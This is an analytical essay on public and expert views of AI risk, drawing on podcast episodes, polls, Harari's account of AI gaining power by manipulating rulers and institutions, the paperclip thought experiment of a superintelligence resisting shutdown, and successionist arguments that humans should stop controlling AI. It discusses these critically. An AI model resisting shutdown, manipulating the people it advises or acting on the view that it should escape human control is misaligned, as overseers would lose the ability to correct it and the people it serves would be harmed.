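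Expectations of everyday harm do differ by income. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 59% of people in households earning under $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 60% of those in households earning over $200,000 expected more good than harm. These results support Harper's claim about who bears the harm, though they only measure who expects to bear it.

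Harper's account of where the fear starts is also plausible. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". It drew more than 110 million views, and Axios reported that millions of people were only then discovering that researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. But many Americans were already worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this concern in 2023. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Both groups had seen the same technology advance, so politics probably explains part of the change.

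The public's fear also differs from the one Harper attributed to Silicon Valley. In the September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In his essay, Harper similarly urged governments to stop leaving AI to "private businesses and billionaires".

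## From late 2024 to 2026: AI as humanity's successor and as an object of faith

Stuart Russell had described machines that might resist being stopped, but Illing's later guests talked more about what people might willingly hand over to AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari appeared on 16 September 2024 in "Yuval Noah Harari on the eclipsing of human intelligence". Julia Longoria followed in spring 2025 and Sigal Samuel in 2026. The arguments below come mostly from the guests' own books, articles, interviews and broadcasts, which don't record any objections Illing raised.

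### Harari on power without a revolt

Harari had already appeared on The Gray Area in *Yuval Noah Harari thinks humans are unstoppable* (2022), released four weeks before ChatGPT. The episode notes list humanity's imaginative "superpower", threats to democracy and the future of AI. The title mostly echoes *Unstoppable Us*, the book for younger readers he had just published, so its contrast with the later episode's title is weak evidence that he went from confidence to alarm.

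Harari's later argument also starts from the "superpower". In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema Magazine in autumn 2024, he said that people dominate the planet because shared stories let them cooperate in huge numbers. The world's best physicist can't build an atom bomb without miners, engineers and farmers, and an ideology that gets them to work together. Experts in ideology usually give the physicists their orders. On this view, power comes from a position in a network, and the cleverest member often doesn't hold that position.

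Harari thinks AI can occupy such positions because it is an agent rather than a tool. The owner of a printing press decides what to print, and a government with an atom bomb decides which city to destroy. An AI could make both decisions itself, and eventually decide which new AIs to develop. He expects millions or billions of these agents, some in banks deciding who gets a loan, some in companies deciding who gets a job, and some in armies choosing targets.

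His book *Nexus* (2024) gives examples from the media and the law. In Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, Facebook's algorithms spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. Managers had set the system to increase engagement, and outrage did that. In Wisconsin in 2013, a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting a computer-generated risk score. The company that sold the software kept its method secret, and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence.

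An AI could gain power without a revolt, as an adviser who controls what the ruler hears. Harari points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while generals, governors and relatives overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He thinks dictators are especially vulnerable because an AI would have only one person to manipulate, and that manipulating a paranoid one would be like "stealing candy from a baby". That seems too confident, since a paranoid ruler might also distrust the AI.

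### Does the mechanism need superintelligence?

It can start without superintelligence. The Wisconsin software calculated a score from a defendant's record and answers to a questionnaire. Institutions adopt such systems because they are cheap, fast or apparently impartial, and the systems only have to be good enough for someone to buy.

But delegating decisions doesn't by itself mean losing control of them. Wisconsin, for example, could ban risk scores next year. People lose control when they can no longer practically take the decisions back. This could happen if a bank has dismissed its loan officers, its rivals approve loans in seconds, and the regulator relies on another AI to check them all. The bank could reverse any one of these steps, but reversing all of them while its competitors carried on would be much harder.

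The result would be an existential risk only if it could last forever. Societies have recovered from terrible institutions before, often after enormous harm, so with AI of ordinary ability Harari's mechanism looks more like a catastrophic risk. Permanent damage would probably require a system that can foresee and block reform, which is close to the machine Russell fears.

Harari proposes building institutions that find and correct their own mistakes. Elections aren't enough, because a government that controls the courts and the press can win every one. More information isn't enough either, because finding the truth is slow and expensive, while making something up costs almost nothing. Somebody therefore has to pay universities, newspapers and courts to find the truth.

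Harari applies the same reasoning to centralised AI. He says the Soviet Union failed because a few officials at the centre couldn't process all the information they received and nothing corrected their mistakes. Some people expect AI to favour dictatorship because it might be able to process that information. Harari replies that the AI would still make mistakes and a dictatorship would still have no mechanism to correct them.

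Lending shows why it helps to have several decision-makers. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse one sound borrower in ten, and their mistakes are independent. Only one sound borrower in a thousand will be refused by all three. If the banks buy the same model, all three will refuse the same one in ten. A bank would normally discover its error when a rival made money from the customers it had refused, but in this case no rival will be lending to them.

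Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disagrees that AI is unlike every earlier technology. In The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), he discussed an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that past technological revolutions are similar enough to AI to guide us. As the episode's title suggests, he and Harari agree that intelligence doesn't automatically give a machine power, but they disagree about whether institutions will be careful in handing it over. The Loomis case supports Harari's view, because the court accepted a score that the defendant could not examine.

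### Longoria on the people who fear AI and the people who build it

"The beliefs AI is built on" followed *Good Robot*, a four-part series that Longoria made for Vox's podcast *Unexplainable*. She began as an outsider and disclosed a possible conflict of interest, since Vox's parent company had recently made a deal with OpenAI.

In the opening episode, which also ran as The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025), Longoria visits a gathering near San Francisco of rationalists, a community that formed around Less Wrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog about correcting errors in one's own thinking. Many of them came to fear AI through a thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It understands love and art but gives them no weight. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, it resists being switched off. It defeats everyone who tries, and finally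 turns the whole galaxy into paperclips.

When Longoria asked how a real disaster might happen, people gave her more thought experiments. One person compared it to a 21st-century army fighting an 11th-century one. The comparison is a reasonable answer, since the medieval soldiers couldn't have described the weapons used against them, but it doesn't show how likely such a fight is.

At 17, Yudkowsky himself wanted a superintelligence to end dictatorship, hunger and 150,000 deaths a day. At about 20, while researching how to build one, he decided that it would almost certainly go badly. His readers came to include people with the money to act on his ideas. According to The TED AI Show, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, accepted his idea that superintelligence would be enormously powerful but ignored his advice not to build it yet.

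Yudkowsky's warnings probably had more effect on who founded the leading laboratories, and how they talk about their work, than on whether anybody would build today's language models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind those models, in 2017 while working on machine translation, and companies had commercial reasons to make it bigger.

Longoria also includes critics who are more worried about present harms, such as bias, lost jobs and lost privacy. One of them calls talk of apocalypse "an enormous distraction". But both these critics and the rationalists have reason to object to OpenAI's decision to improve its models largely by making them bigger, with more text and computing power, because nobody can fully explain how the resulting models work. Rationalists fear such a system because they can't check what it is aiming for, and a job applicant it rejects can't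 find out why. Better tools for seeing how a model reaches its answers would help with both problems.

### Kelsey Piper and Katrina Manson, spring 2026

Kelsey Piper, who appears in *Good Robot* as a Vox colleague, discovered the rationalists at 15 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. She had moved to The Argument by 27 March 2026, when she joined Illing for "A brief update on the AI apocalypse". Vox's notes describe a debate stuck between "total panic" and "total shrug". Illing had made much the same complaint when he introduced Harper.

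According to the notes, the real fear is of powerful systems "sliding into everything before we're ready", which is very close to Harari's fear. Harari explains why a bank or a court might accept an AI. Piper and Illing also discussed the laboratories' incentives, which help explain why companies keep offering more capable AIs before anybody has worked out how to supervise them.

On 20 April, Illing and the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson discussed Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by analysing drone footage and grew into a broader effort to use AI in war. They asked what having a "human in the loop" means. An officer who had to approve 60 targets an hour would have one minute for each, mostly to look at evidence the machine had selected. The officer could refuse, so a person would formally be in charge, but the officer would be unlikely to notice a mistake that the evidence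 didn't show.

Haste also weakens Russell's off-switch argument, which depends on the person judging well. Armies have a strong motive to hurry because the enemy may be hurrying too.

### The case for a successor

Samuel discussed people who would welcome the outcome that Russell and Yudkowsky fear. Her Vox article, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, appeared in late May 2026. The Gray Area interview, *The people who want AI to replace us*, most likely came out in June, because its notes link to the article and a Vox list of episodes that ends on 1 June doesn't include it.

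AI successionism is the view that AI is humanity's rightful successor and that its replacing us would be acceptable or good. In September 2025 Samuel attended a symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", organised by Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher. The case she heard there, together with what other defenders have said, comes down to four premises:

1. Conscious experience is what matters morally, whatever species or material has it.
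2. AI could have far more of it, and better, than people ever will.
3. If so, people should make way for AI and stop trying to control it.
4. AI is going to replace people in any case.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, appealed to the idea that species doesn't matter morally when he accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes his view of digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Many philosophers with no interest in AI share the idea that species is morally irrelevant and use it to argue against cruelty to animals. The idea implies that a conscious machine would count morally, but not that anyone should die to make room for one.

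Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He thinks AI might carry the flame further and feel kinds of bliss that people can't imagine. But nobody knows whether AI is or will be conscious, and if it turns out to feel nothing, handing over the world to it would put out the flame. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AIs have nothing like them.

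Successionists should therefore be in no hurry, even by their own values. Suppose a conscious successor civilisation would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. Taking a thousand years to make sure the machines were conscious would lose a millionth of its value, while getting it wrong would lose all of it. Waiting is then better if the chance of a mistake is more than about one in a million, provided that a thousand years would be enough to settle the question and that nothing destroyed humanity in the meantime.

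Going from "AI would be better" to "people should make way" requires the further assumption that only the total amount of value counts, so that new lives can make up for the loss of existing ones. Someone who accepts this should still ask why the successors need the Earth. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars, so the successors would lose almost nothing by leaving one to humans, and only a very strict maximiser would insist on taking it.

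Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards, argues that AI will inevitably succeed humanity. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his conclusion that "we should not resist" the succession. That doesn't follow from its being inevitable, since death is inevitable too and people sensibly put it off. The last step of his argument for inevitability also assumes that intelligence brings power, which Harari's physicist gives us some reason to doubt.

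### Samuel's objections and the best reply

Samuel answers that value is always value to someone and doesn't come from a cosmic vantage point. Vox quotes her as writing that "we're valuable to us". The philosopher Bernard Williams argued similarly in "The Human Prejudice" that a person could reasonably take humanity's side even if wise and benevolent aliens concluded that the universe would be better without people.

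A successionist can reply that dominant groups have always been valuable to themselves, and have used this to excuse conquest and slavery. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks outsiders don't count, but it is weaker against Samuel, because a person can refuse to die for the benefit of others without denying that those others matter.

Successionists have a stronger case if nobody is killed. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines the children of our minds, and parents expect their children to outlive them. Few regard this as a defeat. If everybody alive lives out a full life, people choose to have fewer children over several centuries, and conscious machines carry on their science and art, then nobody has lost anything, since people who never exist can't miss their lives.

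Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI heirs would be easier to accept if, among other things, they were conscious, were distinct individuals, and were interested in art and philosophy for their own sake. Disagreement remains over whether humanity's end would be bad if it were bad for no one in particular, and over how many of the people now alive would have to consent.

The successionists whom Samuel met over drinks described harsher outcomes. A biologist said that only a select group of people would survive the transformation. A researcher from a major AI company was content for humans to die out, reasoning that the human spirit would live on because AIs had learned from human text. But a library also preserves human text, and it would be a poor substitute for humanity if no one were left to read it.

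Samuel concedes that people will change. Farming has already reshaped the human jaw, so she sees no use in simply telling people to stay as they are, which she takes to be the message of Pope Leo's recent encyclical on AI. She wants a new humanism for judging which changes are worth having. Her concession makes her main objection harder to apply, because she now has to say how different our descendants could become before they stopped being "us".

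She also writes that successionism "is not a fringe view", but her evidence is mixed. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, but that doesn't show they agreed with successionism, and Faggella called the event "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with a speaker who wanted AI to remain a tool. She also cites Altman's post telling the founder of effective accelerationism, a movement for building AI as fast as possible, "you cannot outaccelerate me", which sounds like a boast about speed rather than support for successionism.

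Even a small group could matter, though. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may shape decisions affecting all of civilisation. According to Futurism, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told *The Wall Street Journal* that the believers are few but hold very influential positions. Lanier's description fits Samuel's evidence better than Samuel's own does, and it is still a reason for concern.

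### AI and religion

According to the notes to Samuel's episode, successionism borrows old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. O'Gieblyn had made a similar point about transhumanism, and Harper and Illing had also compared beliefs about AI to religion. Some believers agree, including Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, who calls it a "meta-religion" that involves "having faith" in the universe's drive towards intelligence. Altman has described the goal as "magic intelligence in the sky".

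Predictions of doom also resemble prophecy. An essay from the Social Science Research Council lists the stages as a corrupt present, a prophetic warning, a time of trials and a threat to humanity's survival. But true warnings can follow the same pattern. In 1974 two chemists correctly warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Eleven years later, scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica, and governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases.

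Sounding like prophecy is evidence against a warning only if false alarms sound that way more often than true ones. If 80% of false alarms and 60% of true ones did, someone who started at even odds should become only 57% confident that a prophetic-sounding alarm is false.

Religious ancestry isn't a basis for choosing between the camps, either. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether "TESCREAL", an acronym that groups transhumanism with several other Silicon Valley beliefs, is informative. People who fear extinction and people who welcome a successor may share much of their intellectual history, but they disagree about whether humans should stay in control or give it up.

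The comparison is more useful for explaining why a belief attracts people. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, especially for those building the technology, and that an ideology will spread if it presents humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable. An engineer who fears that her work may end the world can quit, live with the fear, or decide that the ending would be good. This explanation is plausible, but the fact that a belief is comforting isn't evidence that it is false.

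Sincerity doesn't settle the matter either. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed. Their alarm could come from knowing the most about it, but it could also come from faith, since the people closest to a church are often the most devout.

Harari offers a better test, which is whether a belief can be corrected. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* explains that he treats science as often able to correct itself and religion as often unable to. The fear of extinction partly passes, because researchers can test whether models deceive people or resist shutdown, and Yudkowsky has already reversed his position once. The claim that AI would be a more valuable heir is harder to test, as is Samuel's claim that value is always value to someone. Verdon's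 faith has a further problem. Even if the universe tends towards intelligence, it doesn't follow that we should help it do so, since it also tends towards burnt-out stars and nobody thinks we have a duty to bring those about.

Worshipping AI can also weaken the correction that Harari wants. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Anyone who believes them has little reason to ask for outside inspectors. Similarly, a bank manager who thinks the lending model is wiser than any person won't look for the sound borrowers it rejected.
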